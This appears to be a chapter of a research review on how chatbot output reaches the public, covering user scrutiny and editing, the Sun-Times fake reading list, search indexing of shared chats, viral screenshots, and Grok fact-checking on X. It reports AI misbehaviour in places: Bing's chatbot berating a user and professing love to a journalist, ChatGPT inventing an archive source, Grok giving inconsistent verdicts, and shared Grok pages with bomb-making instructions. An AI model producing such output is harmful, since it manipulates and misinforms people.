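Excluding the last group leaves 368,644 replies. In 28.7% of them, users checked or challenged the answer, a behavior Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. The rate was slightly higher in ShareChat, where people made their conversations public (30.3%), than in WildChat (25.2%), but the two collections also differ in their models and users. Some people may also share a conversation because they caught the chatbot in a mistake.

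To test the labels, one person judged 650 of the replies without seeing how the model had sorted them. This reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Some replies the model labelled as accepting may therefore have contained scrutiny. Nobody repeated the review, so it is unclear how often a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

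The 28.7% is not the share of errors that users catch, because users sometimes question correct answers, and a user who checked an answer elsewhere and found it to be true would count as accepting it. Most users who accept an answer and carry on with the conversation probably never post any of it. The study also leaves out answers that got no reply. A satisfied user may copy an answer and close the window, so the data may lack many of the texts that people went on to post.

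Scrutiny also varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. This tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. Faulty code often fails when the user runs it, but nothing similar alerts the user to a false sentence in a blog post. If users question writing the least, that is worrying because they often ask for it in order to show it to someone else, though some writing, such as a birthday poem, contains little to dispute.

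Users who want to check an answer often have little information to start from. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. Both figures are rough. When a person reviewed about 20 of the answers flagged for such language, only two thirds contained it, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The collections also don't preserve everything users saw on screen, so some answers may have come with sources that are missing from the data. Sources can also be lost when someone copies an answer into a post, because the copied text may include "studies show" but leave out a list of sources displayed beside the answer.

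### How much people edit

A user who asks the chatbot no questions may still rewrite its answer before posting it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each (the summaries at the top of research papers). Some participants received abstracts written by the papers' human authors, and others received versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers told half of the groups where the text came from. Participants had a reason to be careful, because they earned $15 plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep participants from handing the work to another chatbot.

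The researchers measured editing by counting the characters participants inserted, deleted or replaced. When participants did not know the source, they changed an average of 310 characters in human abstracts and 245 in AI abstracts. The gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between individual editors. Participants rated the AI abstracts somewhat more readable (73 out of 100, against 68 for the human ones), and they changed less in abstracts they found readable. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones.

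Hazra and colleagues measured how much people changed the abstracts, not whether they caught mistakes. Light editing could mean that smooth prose led inexperienced editors to miss errors, or that a better draft needed fewer changes. When participants had not known the source, reviewers accepted the edited AI abstracts about as often as the human ones.

Students learning English who wrote compositions with the help of chatbots left most of the machine's text in place. *Product vs. Process* (2025) reports that, across 39 compositions, an average of 83.7% of the text was AI-generated, and in one case 99.7%. The students added their own words at a median of five places per composition, and about three quarters of these additions were short. Other users may well edit more, since a student working on an exercise has less at stake than someone posting under their own name.

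Professionals also seem to make light changes. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) compares chatbot drafts with the final versions from 36 respondents, most of whom had written for marketing campaigns. Most of the last chatbot drafts needed only polishing, though some writers had exchanged up to 18 rounds of messages with the chatbot to get them. Many writers asked for several versions and combined the best parts. Counting changes to the last draft misses this selection. Two respondents, working in Egyptian Arabic and Swahili, reported that the chatbot had given wrong information about cultural festivities, so they caught at least some errors.

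There is good evidence that people find their editing worthwhile. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited generated text to fit their personal style. They judged the result closer to their own style than the original, by 0.56 standard deviations, and more usable, by 0.53, both medium-sized effects. For future writing where style matters, 58 preferred to edit AI drafts, 20 to write without AI and 3 to use the drafts unedited. These are the participants' opinions of their own work. In the abstract experiment, where other people judged the results, Hazra and colleagues found that careful stylistic edits were associated with a better chance of acceptance.

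People therefore improve at least the style of what they pass on. It is much less clear how often they correct factual errors. An editor can notice a clumsy sentence just by reading it, but a false date or an invented book title can sound fine.

### Warnings and forced pauses

Participants in the abstract experiment did not edit more when they knew that a machine had written the text. They changed 210 characters on average, compared with 245 when they did not know, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label may still have improved their edits, since the link between careful editing and acceptance was clearest among participants who knew. But participants chose their own edits, so those who edited carefully may simply have been better writers.

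A label saying "AI wrote this" is a weak warning because it does not identify what might be wrong. Chatbots sometimes give more specific advice, such as to consult a doctor or check a figure. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of questioning replies to accepting ones was nearly a quarter higher after answers that suggested checking. For a typical answer, this corresponds to a scrutiny rate of about 33% instead of 28.7%. Expressions of uncertainty were even more weakly associated with scrutiny. Neither result shows that the wording caused the questions, since a chatbot is more likely to hedge on topics that users would doubt anyway.

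Controlled experiments can separate the two, but those that Biswas and Lin review tested how people use AI advice, not what they post. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied "cognitive forcing", which means making people stop and think, for example by asking for their decision before showing them the AI's. This can reduce overreliance on the AI, but takes more effort from the user. Other experiments in the review suggest that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust in an answer even when they support it poorly.

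A forced pause before copying would probably run into the same problem. Users who want to post something quickly have little reason to put up with the delay, and they can retype the text or take a screenshot.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On Sunday, 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books by 15 real authors. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes an apology by Melissa Bell, the head of the newspaper's parent company, which said that ten of the titles and their descriptions were false. One of the invented books was *Tidewater*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the same guide.

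Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, started the list by asking ChatGPT for recommendations. He told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had not checked its answers. The guide also quoted a Cornell food anthropologist who does not seem to exist, and a man whom it wrongly described as working for a national park. The second error surprised Buscaglia. He said that he usually checks his sources and thought he had found the quotation in a magazine or on a website, so he seems to have assumed that a person had already published it.

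Buscaglia sent his first draft to King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. King Features apparently accepted it without substantive changes. The company has a strict policy against using AI to create content and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. Such a ban protects readers only if writers obey it or an editor checks for violations. King Features declined to answer written questions about the policy.

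The Sun-Times circulation department bought the guide, and no journalist reviewed it. Victor Lim, a spokesperson for the parent company, told 404 Media in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had never routinely reviewed King Features' inserts because it "falsely made the assumption" that they had already gone through an editorial process. Bell had approved the arrangement soon after she took over in 2024. In an apology quoted in Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, she admits she did not look closely at the inserts because she did not want to lose revenue. The newspaper then put its own logo on the cover, so readers had good reason to think its newsroom had produced the guide.

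If three people check a text independently and each misses one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. The reading list passed through at least three hands, but each organisation relied on the one before it to check it. Buscaglia told NPR in an email, reported in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, that newspapers trust that the content they buy is accurate.

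Low pay and staff cuts help explain why nobody checked the text. Buscaglia did his freelance work at night after a day job and told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the Sun-Times had just cut its editorial staff by 20%. But better-funded newsrooms make similar mistakes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of someone's views on Canadian politics as a direct quotation, and its editors wrote in a note that the reporter should have checked it.

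Readers eventually caught the errors that the professionals had missed. On Monday evening, a book blogger called Tina TBR posted a photo of the list on Instagram and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. Another user posted it on Bluesky early on Tuesday, and 404 Media published its story a few hours later. By then the guide had gone out with a Sunday paper that has a paid circulation of 51,000.

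Another reader, commenting on *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (2025) on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, recalled thinking on Sunday night that the writing sounded "generic and AI-like". Judging a text by how it sounds is easier than tracing where its claims come from. People seem to judge pictures by appearance too. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) found that only 4% of reasoned comments in a Reddit group that assesses images and videos mentioned tracing the source.

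King Features dismissed Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). The Sun-Times now requires its standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed content and tell readers where it comes from.

### Telling readers that AI was involved

Disclosure could have given King Features' editors a reason to look up the books. Some publications disclose AI use prominently. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, that ran under a note saying ChatGPT had written all of it. Disclosure appears to be rare in medical research, although journals there have rules about it.

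Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial AI-text detector on 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 of them (2.7%) as containing more than 10% generated text, and the monthly share rose from zero to 11.3% over that period. The researchers then searched the acknowledgments, where the journal prints disclosures, for the names of well-known models. Fifteen articles disclosed that a model had helped with the writing, including only six (3.1%) of the 195 flagged articles.

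False positives make this disclosure rate look lower than it is. Before ChatGPT came out, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, probably by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2.2% of articles throughout the period, about 160 of the 195 flagged articles would be false positives. The six disclosures would then come from about 35 articles, which is still only about one in six. The search could also have missed authors who mentioned "an AI tool" without naming a familiar one.

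The detector also missed nine of the fifteen articles whose authors said they had used a model, perhaps because the model had written only a little of the text. Other authors may have used one just as lightly without saying so, and the figures would not include them.

Authors who do not disclose AI use may still have checked every line, and some probably used a model only to improve their English. But the other 189 flagged articles had no acknowledgment that a named model had helped with the writing, so readers could not consider that when deciding what to check.

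## Shared conversation links and search engine indexing

When a user creates a share link, the developer publishes the text on a page of its own website. Outsiders can find and count these pages, which they can rarely do with pasted text. They can also compare the user's intended audience with the people who could open the page.

### From the share button to a search result

According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, Claude's share button creates a snapshot of the conversation, so messages the user sends afterwards stay private unless the user updates the snapshot. Viewers don't need an account, and the link works until the user turns off sharing.

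At this point no search engine has found the page. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* describes two ways a search engine can find it. The site's owner can submit the address, for example in a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines. Or a crawler, the program a search engine uses to read the web by following links, can find the address on a page already known to the search engine, such as a forum thread. Crawlers do not normally see links in private messages, but the recipient can post the link on a page that crawlers read.

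Website owners can restrict search engines in two ways. A robots.txt file lists addresses that crawlers should not open. A noindex instruction, placed in a page's code or in the HTTP header the server sends with it, tells search engines not to list that page.

Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns site owners not to rely on the file to hide pages. If another website links to a blocked page, Google may list the page's address, without a description, even if it has never opened the page. A noindex instruction is more reliable. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops a page from its results once its crawler has read the instruction, even if other sites link to the page. But the crawler has to open the page to read the instruction, so noindex can't work until the site removes any robots.txt block on that page.

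Even a correct noindex instruction works slowly and does not remove a page everywhere. Google may take months to revisit a page it considers unimportant. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* points out that a page removed from Google can still appear in other search engines, which keep their own indexes. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, also saves dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, and a copy there can remain after the original is gone.

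Claude's share addresses contain a long random string, so nobody can find a conversation by guessing its address. But people paste these addresses into emails, chats and posts, and anyone who gets one can open the conversation. *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (julian-b.xyz, 2025) recounts how, in August 2025, a researcher looked up the share links that the Internet Archive had saved and retrieved conversations from 143,142 of them. The links came from services including ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

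Anthropic says it cannot limit a public link to particular people. Its Team and Enterprise customers cannot create public links. Their shared chats open only for signed-in colleagues and, if an administrator allows it, outsiders invited by email, so access depends on who the reader is rather than on the link staying secret.

### Six chatbots in search results

In September 2023, some shared conversations from Google's chatbot, Bard, appeared in Google's search results. Willison explained in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* (2023) that the pages did not set noindex correctly, so Google's crawlers picked some of them up. Google then removed them from its results.

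In June 2025, by contrast, people posted conversations by accident through the share feature in Meta's AI app. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the feature published conversations directly to Discover, a feed inside the app, and that they also appeared in Google. People using the app could see these conversations before search engines found them. Two months later, Meta still allowed search engines to index shared chats.

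ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could also tick a box to let search engines list it. In late July 2025, Fast Company reported that about 4,500 such conversations appeared in Google's results. OpenAI at first called its labelling "sufficiently clear", as Morris notes in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025), but on 31 July it announced that it was removing the checkbox, with the change due to reach all users by the next morning. OpenAI explained in its statement, reprinted in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, that it had wanted to help people discover useful conversations but had given users "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. It also added noindex to the shared pages and asked Google to take them down, according to a post in the AI Incident Database.

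Grok's users had no such checkbox. Its developer, then called xAI, gave every shared conversation a public address and made it available to search engines without warning anyone. Martin (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* on 20 August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of them, by its own estimate. Some pages also gave access to spreadsheets and other files users had uploaded. Users of X had been warning about the indexing since January. xAI did not respond to Martin's questions.

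Anthropic took more care with Claude, giving search engines no list of shared conversations and using its robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay out. On 8 September, Martin reported in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (2025) that Google had still indexed just under 600 conversations, by Google's own estimate. Anthropic said that users had posted the links online. The results disappeared from Google the same day.

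In July 2026 David Konitzny, a researcher at Peec AI, which studies AI search, found shared conversations from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Google search results. *Google indexing DeepSeek chats* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told users "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat but did not mention search engines. Reddit users had discussed the same problem in 2025. Konitzny found that the number of indexed chats had grown considerably during 2026, although he cautioned that his sample was small. Okunytė reports no response from DeepSeek and advises users to delete their links themselves.

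A few days later, on the weekend of 25 July, Reddit users showed that a simple search again brought up shared Claude conversations. WIRED found that the robots.txt block had been in place since at least September 2025, so Anthropic had kept the safeguard that had already failed once. WIRED also examined a sample of the pages and found no noindex tag. But on 27 July, Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reported that Anthropic's server was sending noindex in the header. Both findings may be right, since a page can carry the instruction in its header but not in its code, or Anthropic may have added the header between the two checks. Either way, the robots.txt block kept Google's crawler from reading the instruction.

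Shared conversations soon disappeared from Google's results, but The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* notes that Bing and Brave showed them for longer. Shared Claude documents and apps have separate addresses that the robots.txt file did not cover, and Axios could still find some in Google that Monday afternoon. Anthropic now says that every shared chat page carries a noindex instruction. Google can obey it only if Anthropic also lets Google's crawler open the page.

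### Why the counts differ

Reported numbers for ChatGPT alone range from about 4,500 to 110,000, largely because people counted different things.

| Chatbot and year | Reported number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | about 4,500 | results of a Google search limited to share pages |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | nearly 50,000 | conversations that disappeared from Google's index in one day |
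| ChatGPT, 2025 | nearly 100,000 | indexed conversations that one researcher downloaded |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 110,000 | copies in the Wayback Machine |
| Grok, 2025 | more than 370,000 | Google's estimate of its own results |
| Claude, 2025 | just under 600 | Google's estimate of its own results |
| Claude, 2026 | at least 200 | conversations seen in search results |
| Claude, 2026 | about 612 | Bing's estimate, after Google's results had gone |

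Dataconomy warned early on that the 4,500 figure might not be the total. When a search matches many similar pages, Google shows only some of them unless the user asks for the rest, as Konitzny noticed with DeepSeek. A researcher who saves every page can therefore collect far more than the search first shows. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes such a collection, which included alleged non-disclosure agreements, questions about relationships and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

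The Wayback Machine keeps pages that Google has dropped and may hold others that Google never listed. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports 110,000 archived copies in the Wayback Machine and the removal of nearly 50,000 conversations from Google. These figures describe different collections, so the larger one does not mean that OpenAI failed to remove the conversations from Google.

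TechSpot mentions at least 200 shared Claude conversations indexed in 2026, and The Decoder mentions "thousands". Google's results disappeared before anyone published a careful count, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the number of people affected as unknown in *Think before you link* (2026).

The ChatGPT conversations in Google came from users who had opted in by ticking a box. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the 100,000 collected conversations amount to one for every 7,000 users, accumulated over an unknown period. Grok almost certainly had far fewer users, yet Google listed nearly four times as many of its conversations. The Grok figure is an estimate and the ChatGPT figure is the size of a collection, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer's default setting can affect the number of public pages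 more than the number of users does.

According to Digital Digging, a user only had to press the share button for a ChatGPT conversation to end up in the Wayback Machine. The archived conversations therefore belong in a separate category from those whose users ticked the checkbox to make them searchable. Some users whose chats were archived may have seen the checkbox, understood it and left it empty.

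### Who made the conversations public?

Anthropic places the responsibility on the person who shares. In a July 2026 statement, it said that share links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It added that sharing a conversation makes its content publicly accessible and that third-party services may archive it. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) prints the statement in full.

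Google places the responsibility on the website. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance told WIRED that no search engine controls which pages are public and that Google always respects site owners' instructions on crawling and indexing. Android Authority observes that Google and Anthropic both accept that users may have posted links where search engines could find them. But Google's position implies that Anthropic could have kept even those links out of the results.

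Critics think many users misunderstood the share button. Axios says the risk is that people treat a public link as "a private handoff", and 404 Media, in *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google*, doubts that users realised strangers could search for their chats. Claude users, like DeepSeek users, were told that anyone with the link could view the conversation, which is accurate but easy to misread. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026), sums up Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem".

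The critics have good evidence that people misread share buttons. Nathan Lambert, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, used Grok to summarise his blog posts for his team and learned from Martin that Google had indexed the conversation. If an AI researcher can make this mistake, pressing a share button is weak evidence that an ordinary user meant to publish anything. OpenAI gave users a separate checkbox with a disclaimer and still concluded that too many had shared conversations by accident.

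Anthropic's account of how the links became public may also be incomplete. One Claude user told Martin in 2025 that they had not posted their work-related conversation online. Someone who received the link could have posted it, which would be consistent with Anthropic's account, but then someone other than the user who chose to share the conversation would have made it searchable.

Anthropic has a stronger case when a user posts a link on a public forum, because that user has shown the conversation to everyone who reads the forum, and noindex would not change that. But the developer can keep shared pages out of search results far more easily than its users can. It can mark every shared page noindex with one change to its software, while each user would have to learn how crawlers work and rely on everyone who receives the link to be equally careful.

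### What happened to the pages afterwards

Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging in August 2025 that nobody had made a large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's share pages, and that he would probably have honoured one from OpenAI. Researchers could therefore use the archive to find shared conversations.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, used it to find the addresses of shared conversations, then opened the pages with an automated browser and saved their contents. The resulting collection, which the measurements of users' scrutiny drew on, holds 142,808 conversations in 95 languages: 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from the search chatbot Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and released the data for non-commercial research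 only.

Yan and colleagues say that users shared the conversations voluntarily. Users did choose to press the share button, but the Grok conversations date from December 2024 to October 2025, which includes months when Grok gave no warning about search engines. Some of those users may have agreed to much less than inclusion in a public dataset.

The collection also gives some idea of what people choose to share. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages as toxic, compared with 5.18% in WildChat, whose users had agreed to contribute all their conversations, and 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from a website for trying out different models. Yan and colleagues suggest that people hold back conversations they consider inappropriate. The chatbots and their users also differ between the collections, so selection may explain only part of the gap. Toxic language is easy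 to notice, so the comparison doesn't show whether people also hold back answers that are wrong.

Developers have also trained language models on shared conversations. The researchers who built the chatbot Vicuna in 2023 trained it on conversations from ShareGPT, an earlier collection of 94,145 conversations that users had chosen to publish. The text of those chats could then influence a new model's answers to people who would never see the original pages.

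Search engines can bring the text to new readers more directly. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google in 2023 displayed extracts from some shared Bard conversations above its ordinary results, as featured snippets. One of them answered a question about why Google was slow to index someone's blog posts. People who typed that question into Google got a chatbot's answer without asking for one, and the user who shared the conversation had probably not intended to advise them.

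Chatbots that search the web seem to use shared pages very rarely. Peec AI summarises Konitzny's analysis tracing shared links into AI search. The summary gives a precise figure only for shared Google Docs, not for chats. These documents made up 0.000217% of the addresses that AI search systems retrieved, or about 1 in 460,000. However, for one in eight of the Perplexity prompts that had retrieved a shared document, the same document appeared in more than half of the answers.

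Some people create shared chats to attract readers. Martin found marketers discussing how to have Grok mention their products and then push the shared pages into Google's index. One search consultant demonstrated how a business had used Grok to influence results for companies that write PhD dissertations. It is unclear how well this works, and Nolan notes that Google might treat such pages as spam.

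Security researchers have reported that criminals use search advertisements to lead readers to shared chats that look like ordinary computer help but contain instructions that install malicious software when followed. The chats look more trustworthy than pages on the criminals' own sites because they have genuine addresses on a well-known developer's website.

### Readers of shared pages

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people read shared conversations. Perplexity displays view counts on its pages, and Yan and colleagues recorded them, but their case studies are about how fully chatbots answered requests, which sources they cited and how quickly they replied.

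Most of the pages probably had very few readers. A link that a user sends to a colleague may have only one reader, and a page that Google lists without a description gives searchers little reason to click. In the illustrative week described earlier, a billion users' relays received 500 million views. To match that, each of the 370,000 Grok pages would have needed about 1,350 readers on average. A few may have had that many, especially once journalists and Reddit users began looking for them, but an average that high is very unlikely. Indexed share links therefore probably account for only a small part of the public's exposure to chatbot text, though a featured snippet or an advertisement can bring a single page many readers.

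A shared conversation can harm a user's privacy even if only one person reads it, if that person is the user's employer or a thief. Martin found a password among the Grok conversations. The archived Claude pages that julian-b.xyz examined displayed the full names of the users who had created them. The harm can also extend to other people. According to Search Engine Journal, TechCrunch found Claude files with the names and phone numbers of primary-school-age children.

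Most of this information came from what users typed or uploaded, not from what the model made up. Exposure to chatbot text is a separate problem from the loss of privacy, and a page can cause one without the other. Yan and colleagues removed personal details from their collection, which reduced the harm to privacy but left the chatbots' answers for others to read. Some of the Grok pages revealed nothing about the user but contained instructions for making bombs and illegal drugs, which xAI's rules prohibited.

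Noindex reduces both problems by making the pages harder to find. A developer could also run a conversation through its content filters before creating the public page and refuse to publish instructions of that kind, but it cannot do this when a user takes a screenshot.

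## Screenshots and transcripts that spread widely

A developer can take down a shared page but not a screenshot. A user who gets a striking answer screenshots the best passage, often crops out the request that produced it, and posts it. Other people repost it and journalists may print it, so one conversation can reach millions of people who have never used the chatbot.

Cropping out the request can change what an answer seems to show. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reprints an exchange from X in which a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about deadly rains in Nepal, with swear words and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did so. Anyone who saw only the answer would think that the chatbot had mocked the dead unprompted.

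### Why viral answers are unusual

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers and one in 100,000 is bizarre, which makes 1,000 bizarre answers. If users post one in five of these but only one in a million of the others, the public sees 200 bizarre answers and 100 ordinary ones. Two thirds of the posted answers are then bizarre, compared with 0.001% of all answers. The general rule is:

Odds of bizarre among posts = odds of bizarre among all answers × (relay rate of bizarre answers ÷ relay rate of ordinary answers)

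In this example, chatbots give about one bizarre answer for every 100,000 ordinary ones, but users are 200,000 times as likely to post a bizarre answer, so bizarre answers outnumber ordinary ones 2 to 1 among posts. If a bizarre post also gets 10,000 views on average and an ordinary one gets 50, bizarre answers account for 99.8% of all views.

If the developer then makes bizarre answers ten times rarer, users post 20 of them instead of 200, but those 20 still get 97.6% of the views. People who know the chatbot only from viral posts would hardly notice the improvement. A genuine screenshot proves that a model can produce a certain text, but is almost no evidence of how often it does.

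These relay rates are invented, and people don't always prefer to share bizarre output. The shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected averaged 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, and the chatbots' replies were about twice as long. The length of these conversations and their low rate of toxic language suggest that people often use share links for long, useful exchanges, though such exchanges rarely become famous.

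### The Bing transcripts of February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Six days later Jon Uleis posted screenshots on Twitter, now X, of a chat that began when a user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and added, "You have not been a good user." TechSpot's *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird* reports that more such exchanges appeared every day that week.

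Kevin Roose's column about his two-hour conversation with the Bing chatbot followed on 16 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose that it loved him and claimed that he was "not happily married". The New York Times put the exchange on its front page (Fortune, 2023). It also published the full transcript (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes*, 2023), so readers could check what Roose had typed. Only people in the preview could use the chatbot, so everyone else read its output secondhand.

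On 17 February, the day after the column appeared, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long chats could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's chat was therefore unusually long, though Microsoft did not say how often long chats went wrong. The cap would have cut his conversation short, but it might not have prevented the *Avatar 2* exchange, which turned bizarre in fewer than five turns.

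Microsoft also restricted what the chatbot would discuss. The chatbot began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or code name, the South China Morning Post reported. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that it now refused to answer even "How are you?" Five days after setting the cap, Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* describes a later update that raised the limits to 15 and 150 and let users share the chatbot's answers on Facebook and other sites.

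### Conversations that are public from the start

Bing's users had to copy an answer before anyone else could see it. Since March 2025, anyone on X can tag Grok in a public thread, and its answer appears there. The user chooses to ask in public, but no person reviews the answer before it is posted. The answer is relayed only if someone then reposts it, quotes it or posts a screenshot.

Migliarini and colleagues collected 182,707 of these threads, containing 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. They searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks and reconstructed the conversation around each reply. Software then sorted the threads by topic, and the most frequent topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. The researchers conclude that users often treat Grok as an authoritative judge in political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential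 candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok named one.

A random sample is less political. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025. Politics came up in 38.0% of them and entertainment in 35.5%. In about 18% of requests, users asked Grok to verify something.

In the @GrokSet threads, excluding each thread's opening post, human posts averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies, while Grok's averaged 38.8 and 2.55. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts. But quoting, which relays a post to the quoting user's own followers, was slightly more common for Grok's posts (0.68 quotes per post, against 0.55 for human posts), although the margins of error overlap.

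A few popular replies raise these averages. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply got 44 views and no likes. That audience is small, but every reply has a chance of being seen. In the illustrative week described earlier, users posted one in every 1,000 outputs, each to 50 people, for an average of 0.05 outside views per output. The median Grok reply gets almost 900 times as many, though some of its 44 views come from the person who asked.

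Detection software flagged 366 of these replies, or 0.09%, for offensive language, and none of those was a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Migliarini and colleagues read the flagged replies and found that users had typically told Grok to play a character or had sworn at it first. They caution that X may have removed worse examples before they collected the data.

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply in a thread may leave out the question, the post it refers to and any objections underneath, which people reading the thread can usually see.

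### Chatbot answers as evidence in breaking news

Users sent Grok the message "Is this true?" more often than any other during its first six months on X, according to Indicator. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and the Perplexity bot on X between February and September 2025.

The main alternative on X is Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that contributors with differing views rate as helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that a helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post, while Grok answered a median of 2.68 minutes after a request. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026 and found that only 3.3% ever displayed a note.

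Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. Wack and Warren cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues of 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so many of the posts must have been hard to judge. In Wack and Warren's own data, a Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but both models could have made the same mistakes. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source that readers could check.

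During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it invited people to ask Grok whether it was real. Grok contradicted him, but others kept asking, and it answered 312 times in all. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that, before a community note appeared, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Sometimes Grok confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

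This inconsistency helps people who want a particular answer. If each reply independently has a 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to post. They could also copy one from another user's thread without asking the chatbot themselves.

Most people who relay a wrong answer probably believe it. On 9 June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photos of troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. One of the earliest replies included a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that placed the scene at Kabul airport in August 2021 and named a military archive as its source. Others repeated the claim, and one user made a video about it. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched the archive and found no such photos. The San Francisco Chronicle had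 published the two photos the same day Newsom posted them.

The woman who posted the screenshot ran an image search only afterwards. She found the Chronicle's article and wrote that the photos were clearly not from Afghanistan. The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* says the ChatGPT answer set off "a flood of rumors". Grok was giving similar answers at the time, so it is unclear how much each chatbot contributed, and asking Grok to check the answer would not have helped her.

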